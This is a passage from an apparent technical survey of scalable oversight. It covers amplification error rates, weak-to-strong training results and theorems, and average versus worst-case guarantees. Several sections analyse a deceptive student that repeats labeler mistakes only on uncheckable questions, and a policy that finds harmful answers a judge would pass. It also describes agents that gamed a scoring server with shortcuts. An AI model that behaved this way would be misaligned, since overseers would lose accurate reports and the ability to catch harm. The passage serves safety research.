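Now take the full tree that five rounds stand for, with ten subquestions at every node. It contains

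$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 111{,}111$$

calls, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 111 errors. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority counts, the error rate per question falls to about 3 in a million, and the expected number of errors falls to 0.33. With five copies it is about 0.001.

But copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The table shows how the three-copy vote performs if some of the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong.

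| Share of errors common to all copies | Expected errors in the tree after voting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 1% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 11 |
| All | 111 |

Once a tenth of the errors are common to all the copies, adding more votes hardly helps. Voting would leave about 11 errors with either five copies or five hundred.

How much an error matters depends on the step that uses it. If every question needs all ten subanswers to be right, any error in the tree makes the final answer wrong. If each step can tolerate one wrong subanswer and errors are independent, the final answer is wrong about 0.105% of the time, barely more often than a single call. An adversary could still make it wrong with one error at the top or two among the ten answers directly below.

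Errors also tend to cluster within a task. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax calculation with five required steps, in which a wrong classification at the start can bias every later step. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the whole calculation is right 59% of the time. If the errors all fall on the same difficult tenth of cases, the calculation is right 90% of the time. Clustering improves average accuracy but leaves a group of cases on which the system always fails.

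### Tests with newer models

The longest chain so far comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to the model handled each move, and the system kept sampling answers until one led the others by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that the right move wins is at least

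$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing every move without an error, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The team used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

The calculation assumes independent errors, which seems to have been roughly true for most moves. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong twice. But a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced such shared errors by discarding very long or badly formatted answers. The prompt also contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known decomposition, not whether anyone can find one.

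*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic questions. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and it combined the answers. On the questions where the model had been least confident, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points in reading comprehension, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on factual questions that require searching. It didn't rise on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the model split the subject matter of the conversation into parts and left out the question of whether anyone was lying. Each deception test contributed only about ten questions, but this kind of failure matters most for oversight.

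The person's errors may not be independent of the model's either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people working alone with people who received a similar breakdown from Google's Gemini model, on 3,957 questions related to safety. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. On one set of cultural questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the subanswers, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

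In the bound above, $h$ counts only the errors people make when every subanswer is right. The result from Shi and colleagues suggests that people are also less likely to correct a wrong subanswer once they have seen it. They found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Gemini and Claude Sonnet, and 0.41 between those of people and models. Copies of a single model presumably share even more errors. None of these studies trained a new model on the combined answers, so they test only one step of amplification.

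### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed two ways to stop failures from accumulating. One of them, reliability amplification, deals with copies that fail occasionally and by chance. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of working against the group, and one such copy is enough to spoil the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time.

He suggested drawing three copies, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy is bad with probability 1%, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the two good copies can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The scheme therefore improves on a single copy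 only if good copies recognise good proposals better than chance.

Ordinary computers correct errors by repeating a calculation and taking the majority answer. This works because a calculation has one right answer, but a decision can have many. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy of the AI choosing at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. He also assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable bad copy could steer the discussion. For plans that take many steps, the copies also have to agree on shared notes that any of them could continue from.

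Discussion takes time, so each reliability step reduces ability somewhat. If a step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10 and a step of reliability amplification divides it by 100, one reliability step offsets the added failures from two capability steps. The scheme then makes progress if the two capability steps add more ability than the reliability step removes. Christiano thought it quite plausible that real procedures would meet a condition of this kind, but he wasn't sure.

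Majority voting raises the failure rate on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy fails 60% of the time on some question, the majority of three fails 65% of the time. A commenter raised this problem, and security amplification is meant to address it.

### Security amplification

Christiano calls a message an attack if it makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. In *universality and security amplification*, he uses himself as the example. If a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage a project, it would also persuade ten copies of him. Security amplification tries to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

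His idea is that the agent's copies work as a group and no copy sees the whole message. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. One copy could handle a single word, another the relation between two words, and a third could reason about "the sentence with these parts" without reading it. To trigger the failure, an attacker would then have to make the group itself reconstruct the phrase.

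To make this more precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a query $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q),$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the chance that a person asked to think of queries at random would come up with $Q$. The person spends half the time inventing a question and picking one of its subquestions. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than either. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as it drops about 5 bits of information.

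Repeatedly breaking questions down should eventually produce pieces too simple to contain an attack. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random queries would include no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. Ten people writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, so he thought the assumption about $10^8$ queries could be tested. He admitted that his definition of complexity couldn't be the right one.

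This loses some ability. People can't explain everything they know how to do, and a group that translates French without anyone reading a whole sentence will translate badly. Christiano accepts this if the remaining pieces are enough to build up arbitrarily capable reasoning, a property he calls universality. It is an open question whether they are.

A group may also be unsafe even if each of its members is safe. Christiano's example is a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question is harmless, but together they start the search over predicted preferences described earlier. A commenter added that groups following simple rules easily become able to run any program, so an attacker might program the group without persuading any member. Christiano later noted that splitting up messages can't work on its own, though he still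 found the general approach plausible.

Reliability amplification reduces failures that happen by chance, and security amplification is meant to make the worst input harder to find. Even if both worked, they would remove only weaknesses inherited from the person, and training on the group's answers can introduce new ones.

### The ideal tree and the trained model

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* objects to the scheme as a whole. It finds no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works" and argues that answers to one objection tend to make others worse. The two kinds of amplification give this some support, because voters have to see enough of a problem to recognise a good proposal, while security requires each of them to see as little as possible.

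A consistent setting may still exist despite this objection. The 2018 experiments found one for five puzzles, though without human error or attackers. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the full scheme will work, but it doesn't contradict the 2018 paper's claims. The paper calls its experiments a first step, and Christiano and Amodei wrote in their announcement on OpenAI's website that they had explored the methods only "in a preliminary way".

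Even if 111,111 careful people would give a trustworthy answer, a model trained to approximate them might not, and none of the work discussed here argues that it must. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, training ends with an agent that "approximates" (their quotation marks) an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. They warn that the trained agent may solve the task in a totally different way from the person's decomposition.

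The paper counts that freedom as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But it also means that evidence about the team doesn't apply to the model without a further argument about training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the general requirement that designers have good reasons to believe training will correctly amplify human oversight to situations people can't directly understand.

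A direct test would compare the model's answers with the full tree's on questions unlike those used in training. The 2018 tests used held-out puzzles of sizes 8 to 64, the same range as in training. They show that the model learned to match the tree within that range, but they don't show what it would do outside it.

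## What do weak-to-strong experiments and theorems show?

Iterated amplification is meant to give a model good answers to imitate, whereas weak-to-strong training gives it answers that are often wrong and relies on the model not imitating them too closely. Burns and colleagues had reason to expect this to work because a large pretrained model has already learned a great deal about most tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task the developer means. If a model can write complicated code, it probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked, and even a poor labeler might give enough examples to elicit that knowledge. But a policy that predicts what the labeler will say fits the labels even better than one that does the intended task.

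### How much of the gap the students closed

Burns and colleagues call the small model the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student. If they score $w$ and $s$, and the student's ceiling, its score after training on correct labels, is $c$, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

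| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of the best simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Clear gains from a chain of intermediate models |
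| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | A gain of 10 to 20 points from first training on the replies without the preferences |

An extra term in the training objective, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels, helped on language tasks but slightly hurt small students. The chain of models, in which each model labels examples for the next larger one, worked in chess, helped little on language tasks and did not help with preference prediction. Preference prediction is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

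The students might have done well because their pretraining text already contained human answers to similar questions. To check this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an old image classifier, label pictures for newer models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling of 74.9%, without having seen human answers for the task.

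All of these scores are averages over test questions, and an average can hide a lack of improvement on the hardest ones. In a separate chess experiment, researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Average performance improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. The training labels contained no errors, but they didn't cover hard puzzles, the kind of question an overseer most needs help with.

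### Same accuracy, different mistakes

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the supervisor's accuracy determines how well the student does. For each dataset, they trained students on several sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a weak model. One set was the weak model's own labels. They made each of the others by starting with correct labels and reversing some of them: a random selection, or those for the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or the questions it got right with most confidence.

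The results varied widely, although every labeler was equally accurate. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned the pattern in the labels rather than the errors. When the errors came from a weak model, students often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner, since "reverse the answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn.

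A student's PGR can depend heavily on how the labeler's errors are distributed, even at a fixed error rate. Suppose the ceiling is 100%, a labeler gets 20% of the questions wrong, and the questions come in groups of 15 so similar that a student answers all 15 the same way. If the errors are random and the student adopts the majority label in each group, it is wrong about 0.4% of the time and its PGR is 98%. If the labeler instead mislabels every question in a fifth of the groups and none in the rest, the student is wrong 20% of the time and its PGR is zero.

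Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the student can easily copy its supervisor. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features and let the student see every feature the supervisor used, so it could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. Students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with random ones at the same rate, students were far more accurate than the labels they had learned from. In a more extreme experiment, they added a sentence stating the supervisor's answer to every question and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

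These are the paper's most important results for anyone applying it to people, because a labeler's accuracy doesn't predict what a student will learn. Even if we know that human experts are right 90% of the time on some task, we know little about the model that learns from them. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that lead to good results, such as random ones, and that the distribution of human errors is what matters.

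*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) started from the idea that a student gains when it and its supervisor know different things. It tested whether the similarity between the two models predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reports that gains depend on both this complementary knowledge and accuracy. It also analyses a simplified student that can represent only some of its supervisors' errors. The student inherits those errors and filters out the rest, so the best supervisor may not be the most accurate one. If a developer combines several supervisors and weights them by their own errors, the student's error can exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large factor.

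### Results since 2023

Newer experiments have come much closer to the ceiling, though they measure the gap differently. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether each of that model's labels was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. On general knowledge questions, these students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, better in one and worse in two.

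Their recovery figure starts from the student's score before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. In one pairing, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8% and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, a recovery of 12%. The same scores give a PGR of 83%, but the untrained student already had a PGR of 81%. Filtering the labels raised the score to 80.9%, a recovery of 96% and a PGR of 99%. A high PGR therefore shows that weak supervision taught the student something only if the student couldn't already do the task.

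The filter needs some correct labels, though they can come from a different dataset with the same format. It transferred well from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but got worse when the format changed, for instance to chess puzzles. It also uses the supervisor's internal activations, which a developer doesn't have when the supervisor is a person.

In 2026, AI agents produced the largest jump in performance gap recovered (PGR). Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion on a preference task like the one where Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about 18,000 dollars. The newsletter Import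 AI (2026) covered the study in April, mainly as a result about automated research.

The gains didn't transfer reliably. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained judgment, which was much worse there. The team also took a method that had earlier reached 0.78 and tried it on a production-scale task with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model. This method estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of question and corrects the labels accordingly, using the student's untrained preferences as a second opinion. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences poorly. They also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and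 models they were developed on.

### When a consistent student can't copy

Several theorems explain how a student can do better than its labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor whose errors are fixed, so asking again gives the same answer. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that learned only those two words would reproduce every label and be useless on the unlabeled reviews.

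Their theorems rule this student out by assuming that the student is robust and that the data has a property called expansion. A robust student usually gives the same answer to an input and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of a review. Expansion roughly means that wrongly labeled inputs have many correctly labeled neighbours. A student that is right about the correctly labeled reviews and consistent across paraphrases will then also be right about many of the wrongly labeled ones.

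Take the reviews of one type, say the negative ones, that the rule labels, and let $\alpha$ be the share it labels wrongly. Let $c$ measure expansion. If a student $f$ matches the labels $\tilde y$ and is robust on enough of these reviews, its true error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}(f,y) \le \text{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Pr[f \text{ not robust}].$$

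Without expansion, $c$ is zero and the bound on a robust student's error rate is $\text{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha$, which is just its rate of disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error rate. A larger $c$ lowers the bound, possibly below $\alpha$.

Lang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's representations of the reviews, using only the labels from the rule. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. In the worst of five training runs, the classifier was wrong on 4% of the negative reviews and 35% of the positive ones, so it improved on the rule for negative reviews but did slightly worse on positive ones. The theorem's upper limits on these error rates, 5% and 37%, had indicated the same pattern. To compute these limits, the researchers estimated the expansion $c$ as the smallest value found in a random search,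 since finding the true minimum is intractable. The real expansion could therefore be lower. Measuring it also required the correct labels.

The theorem holds for every classifier in a given class that meets its conditions, including the worst one, so it makes no assumption about how training chose the classifier. For instance, a student that copied all the rule's labels on the negative reviews would have an error rate of 11%. With the measured value of $c$, the theorem implies a much lower error rate for a student that is inconsistent on at most 29% of those reviews, so a student could only have copied all the labels if it was inconsistent on more than 29%. Training matters because it determines whether the student meets the conditions.

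The guarantee is about average error over inputs. For reviews that the rule doesn't label, Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound that can never go below a threshold $q$, because groups of mistakes smaller than $q$ need not have any correctly labeled neighbours. If $q$ is 1%, the student can get every review wrong in some particular 1% of the reviews.

Human errors may not meet the expansion condition either. A person who misunderstands a question will usually misunderstand its paraphrases too, so the wrongly labeled questions may have only wrongly labeled neighbours. In that case $c$ is zero, and a student could copy every label and be perfectly consistent, with an error rate of exactly $\alpha$.

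### A student that could copy but doesn't

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a particular learning algorithm instead of a class of students. Both models are linear classifiers on random, normally distributed features. The student's features include all the supervisor's features but give more weight to the direction that determines the right answer. Each model learns the linear function with the smallest weights that fits its training labels exactly. Gradient descent tends towards this function if it starts from zero.

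The supervisor learns from $n$ correct labels, too few for it to do much better than a coin flip, and then labels $m$ new examples for the student. Wu and Sahai prove that, as $n$ grows, the student's error rate goes to zero if $m$ is large enough and to 50% if $m$ is too small. The threshold depends on the features. For one choice of the model's parameters it is $n^{1.1}$, and the result covers values of $m$ up to $n^{1.4}$. With 1,000 correct labels, these would be about 2,000 and 16,000 weak labels, but the theorem describes a limit, so these figures only indicate scale. In simulations with 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

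This is an unusually clear case of good and bad policies fitting the same data. The student could copy its supervisor exactly, which would match all $m$ of the supervisor's labels but be wrong almost half the time. The function it actually learns also matches all $m$ labels but is nearly always right. The worst case over policies that fit the labels is therefore about as bad as random guessing, even though training typically produces a policy that is close to perfect. The student spreads the supervisor's errors thinly over a huge number of features, so they largely cancel out, an effect called "benign overfitting".

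A different learner might not do this. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels greatly outnumber the student's features. They also conjecture that if the supervisor's mistakes lie along a direction to which the student gives moderate weight, enough weak labels would teach the student to copy them. More data from the same supervisor could therefore help at first and then hurt. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find other ways a student can outperform its supervisor in simple models. For example, it can learn easy features of the task from its supervisor and use its own pretraining for the hard ones that the supervisor can't capture.

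### Disagreement limits the gain and the loss

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make hardly any assumptions about the label errors. Let $L_w$ and $L_s$ be the average losses of the supervisor and the student, measured by how far their predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and let $D$ be the average gap between the two models' predictions on the same scale. Then

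$$L_w - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; L_s \;\le\; L_w + C\sqrt{D},$$

where $C$ is a constant. An ordinary error rate gives a simpler version. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of yes/no questions and the student disagrees with it on 15%, the student is wrong on at least 5% and at most 35%. It reaches 5% if every disagreement corrects a mistake and 35% if every disagreement introduces one.

This holds for any two models, so it covers the worst policy as well as the typical one, but the range is wide and doesn't determine where the student will fall. A developer can measure the disagreement without knowing any right answers. That gives the most the student could have gained, but doesn't show whether it gained anything. Yao and colleagues describe a paradox in the method. The student is trained to agree with the supervisor, but the more it agrees, the less it can improve on the supervisor.

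Yao and colleagues prove that if a student agrees closely with its supervisor, its calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy) can't be much lower than the supervisor's. For regression tasks, they prove a stronger result that, under an assumption about the models' confidence, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. This guarantee excludes students that disagree and are wrong, so it depends mostly on its assumptions.

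### Could the student learn its supervisor's mistakes?

The obvious objection to weak-to-strong training is that a strong model can become a human simulator, like the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and copy its supervisor's mistakes. This is possible, and Burns and colleagues discuss it at length. They write that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

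Some bad policy fits the data from any training method, as explained earlier. The possibility of copying is therefore an objection to this method only if there is evidence about which policy training selects, and doesn't by itself show that the method can't work.

The evidence is mixed, but it shows that students learn some of their supervisors' errors and that longer training makes this worse. In the 2023 experiments, students trained on weak labels without any added technique agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%. On preference prediction with a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping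 training at the best moment, which requires knowing the right answers, would have raised PGR by 15 points.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence term reduced copying further. In some of the cases where it worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

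Burns and colleagues warn against extending this trend to human supervisors. Their large models had no particular reason to be good at predicting small models, but a model pretrained on human writing is very good at predicting people, and will probably improve as it grows. Larger models may therefore find it easier to copy human labelers, even though they found it harder to copy the small models in the experiments. Burns and colleagues think this could have inflated their results. The experiment in which the question stated the supervisor's answer was a deliberately extreme test of how bad the results can get when copying is as easy as possible. A more direct test would have people label questions whose answers the researchers know, and measure whether larger students repeat more or fewer of the human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar, using third-grade children to supervise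 strong models.

### A high score and a model that knows its labelers

The opposite error is to take a high PGR as evidence that a model would be safe even if it knew how its labelers err and wanted to exploit those errors. Burns and colleagues don't claim this. They assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals of their own, and so won't be deceptive from the start. They say this assumption should be checked, and that strong benchmark performance alone won't provide the reliability that high-stakes settings need. The term "near-lossless" could still mislead readers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use it for students whose average test scores are about the same as if they had been trained on correct labels.

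Suppose that labelers are wrong on 10% of questions and a student can tell which ones. Researchers can compute its PGR only on questions with known answers. If the student recognises those questions and answers them correctly, its PGR is 100%. On questions that nobody can check, it could strategically repeat the labelers' mistakes without lowering its score. Scalable oversight matters most on these uncheckable questions, where PGR can't be measured.

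The theorems don't cover this student either. Lang and colleagues' conditions allow small groups of errors anywhere, and a student that misbehaves on one topic can answer every paraphrase of a question on that topic consistently. Wu and Sahai's student is the output of a fixed formula and has no goal that could affect its answers. Yao and colleagues' bound applies to any model, including a deceptive one, but it limits only the average loss, so a student that disagreed with its labelers on 1% of questions could still choose which questions those were.

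A second gap is that the experiments do not test whether a student would hold up if another model trained against it. Burns and colleagues hope to use strong students as reward models or safety classifiers for other systems. They leave the test of robustness for future work and assume that the students will hold up or that little such training will be necessary. A PGR of 0.97 on ordinary preferences does not measure how well a student judges answers that another model has found by exploiting the student's errors.

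The experiment by Wen and colleagues contains a small example of such a search. Their agents, rather than the student, were working to raise the score, and could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the right answers. On the mathematics task, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the programming task, they learned to group solutions by the model that had written them and found which groups were more often right. Neither trick used the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge. The researchers had already removed the patterns they could think of from the data, and they kept both tasks out of the main search because of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same kinds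 of shortcut.

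## Can one kind of guarantee stand in for another?

If a policy fails by accident, a developer can estimate separately how often it fails, how often the judge misses a failure and how often a failure does serious damage, and then multiply the three. That multiplication is invalid if the policy looks for weak points, as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did with their test server.

### When worst cases coincide

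Suppose a system handles a million requests, and 1,000 of them give it a chance to do serious damage. It answers 1% of requests wrongly, and a judge who reviews its answers misses 1% of the wrong ones. If both kinds of error occur at random, the system gets about 10 of the dangerous requests wrong, and the judge has roughly a 10% chance of missing at least one of those errors.

Now suppose the policy can tell which requests are dangerous and can predict the judge. It answers the other 999,000 requests correctly, so its error rate falls to 0.1%. For each dangerous request, it searches for a harmful answer that the judge would pass, as described earlier. With 500 candidates per request, and if the judge's errors are independent, it finds one for about 993 of the 1,000 requests. The policy is now more accurate on average and the judge is unchanged, but the expected number of undetected serious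 failures has risen from 0.1 to about 993.

In this situation the worst case over inputs and the worst case over judge errors are no longer separate, because a single search finds an input and a judge error that go together. UK AISI had this in mind when it warned, as described earlier, that a capable model might control which cases make up the failing share $\varepsilon$. Let $h(x)$ be the harm that a wrong answer to input $x$ would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If errors are unrelated to harm, the expected harm per request is

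$$\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)].$$

If the policy chooses which inputs it gets wrong, the expected harm can be as high as $\varepsilon$ times the average of $h$ over the most harmful $\varepsilon$-share of inputs. Leaving the judge aside, these formulas give 10 and 1,000 serious failures per million requests in the example. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.2% would cut the first figure to 2 but leave the second at 1,000. The second figure falls only once the error rate is below 0.1%, the share of requests that are dangerous.

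A judge's mistakes might also be less harmful than random ones. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors, so the errors they miss don't matter much. If so, an error rate overstates the risk from a policy that fails by accident. But this tendency isn't enough against a policy that can predict the judge, because the judge would have to catch every severe error the policy could find, which is again a worst-case claim.

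### Why the random seed is different

A policy can respond to inputs and judgments because they come after it exists. The random seed is set earlier, so the policy can't choose it, and the risk from bad runs still depends on how common they are. Suppose 1% of training runs produce the policy that recognizes its opportunities and the rest produce one that errs at random. Again leaving the judge aside, the expected number of serious failures is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 20. Halving the share of bad runs would reduce this to about 15.

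The two exceptions, described earlier, are a developer who searches among seeds by keeping the best-scoring of many runs, and a model that can influence its later versions by holding back during training.

### Two questions and two policies

Even without a hostile policy, a guarantee about averages doesn't imply a guarantee about every input. Suppose there are only two questions and two policies. Policy A is right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, and policy B is the reverse. If question 1 comes up with probability $p$, A errs with probability $1-p$ and B with probability $p$. The smaller of these is never above 50%, so for every distribution over the questions, there is a policy that errs at most half the time. But each policy is always wrong on one of the questions.

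A developer can do better by flipping a coin for each question to decide which policy answers. This mixture errs half the time on question 1 and half the time on question 2. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that such a mixture always exists when the numbers of questions and policies are finite. If $\sigma$ stands for a random mixture of policies, then

$$\max_{D}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(\pi,x)] \;=\; \min_{\sigma}\,\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma}[e(\pi,x)].$$

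In the example, both sides are 50%, but the best single policy has a worst-case error of 100%. So "for every distribution there is a good policy" can be replaced with "there is a mixture that does equally well on every question", but not with "there is one policy that does well on every question". The order of the phrases determines who chooses second. In the first statement, the developer picks the policy after learning the distribution, while in the last, whoever picks the question already knows the policy.

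The coin has to be flipped again each time a question is asked. Someone who asks question 2 twenty times then gets about ten wrong answers from the mixture. If the developer flips once and deploys the result, the same person gets either no wrong answers or twenty. Training a model with a random seed is like flipping the coin once. Even if half of all runs produced A and half produced B, whichever one was deployed would still fail completely on one question.

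A guarantee about average error under every distribution can sometimes be turned into a stronger guarantee that every question is answered correctly. For example, three policies might answer three yes/no questions, each getting a different one wrong. Under any distribution, the least likely question has a probability of at most a third, so the policy that misses it errs at most a third of the time. A majority vote of the three policies is right on every question, because two of them are always right. More generally, if for every distribution some policy beats a coin flip by a fixed margin, then a weighted vote of policies is right on every question. Boosting, a standard machine learning technique, builds such votes by repeatedly training on the questions that earlier policies got wrong.

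The condition is demanding, because "every distribution" includes the one in which only dangerous requests come up. If the available policies are copies of a model that all recognize the same opportunity, none of them does well on that distribution, and a vote among them fails too. The labels must also be right, because if the labeler is wrong about a question, boosting will produce a vote that is reliably wrong about it. Boosting therefore turns an average over inputs into a worst case over inputs, but it does not correct the labeler's errors.

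If a single policy errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, and no input is more than $K$ times as common in deployment as in training, the policy errs on at most a share $K\varepsilon$ in deployment. For example, an error rate of 1% with $K = 20$ gives a limit of 20%. If a policy always gives the same answer to the same question, and its error rate is lower than the probability of the least likely question, it makes no errors. With 1,000 equally likely questions, any error rate below 0.1% must therefore be zero. This doesn't help with open-ended text, where almost every input is so improbable that the error rate can't realistically be shown to be lower than its probability.

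An average over training runs similarly limits how many runs can be bad. In the example at the beginning, the expected error rate was about 1.2%. That figure alone implies that at most 11% of runs can have an error rate of 11% or more. The true share was one run in 1,000, so the limit is valid but very loose.

### Retraining as the inputs change

In online training, a developer keeps training a system on the inputs it meets in use. The developer therefore moves second, adapting the policy to inputs that have already arrived. *Low stakes alignment* explains why this could be enough when no small number of decisions matters much.

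Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves like an aligned model ever after. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y^*_t$ the output of the aligned model. Acting well from the next step onwards means giving $y^*_{t+1}$ next, so $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss is a sum of losses from single decisions:

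$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The developer doesn't have to foresee which inputs will be tricky, as long as training on each decision after it happens keeps this sum small. For convex problems, the square-root bound given earlier holds for any sequence of inputs, including one an adversary chose.

Because neural networks aren't convex, Christiano compares a system with the best model that training can learn, not the best possible model. He considers this fair because the aligned and the unaligned system both suffer if gradient descent can't find the best possible model. Researchers would have to show anyway that a good alignment method doesn't make the aligned model much harder to find than the unaligned one. He said he would revise this view if experiments showed that online bounds fail in practice. He also concedes that nobody can compute the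 utilities exactly, since a decision's effects may take years to appear, so the comparison has to rely on reasonable expectations.

A limit on the total loss doesn't control when the losses occur. If each wrong decision adds one unit of loss, the system learns after every decision, and the constant factor is 1, then the bound allows a total loss of up to 1,000 units over a million decisions. A system that made no mistakes in its first 999,000 decisions could get each of the last 1,000 wrong and still satisfy the bound. If each of those 1,000 decisions could do irreversible harm, the developer wouldn't have a chance to retrain the system before harm was done.

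### The four claims of the debate safety case

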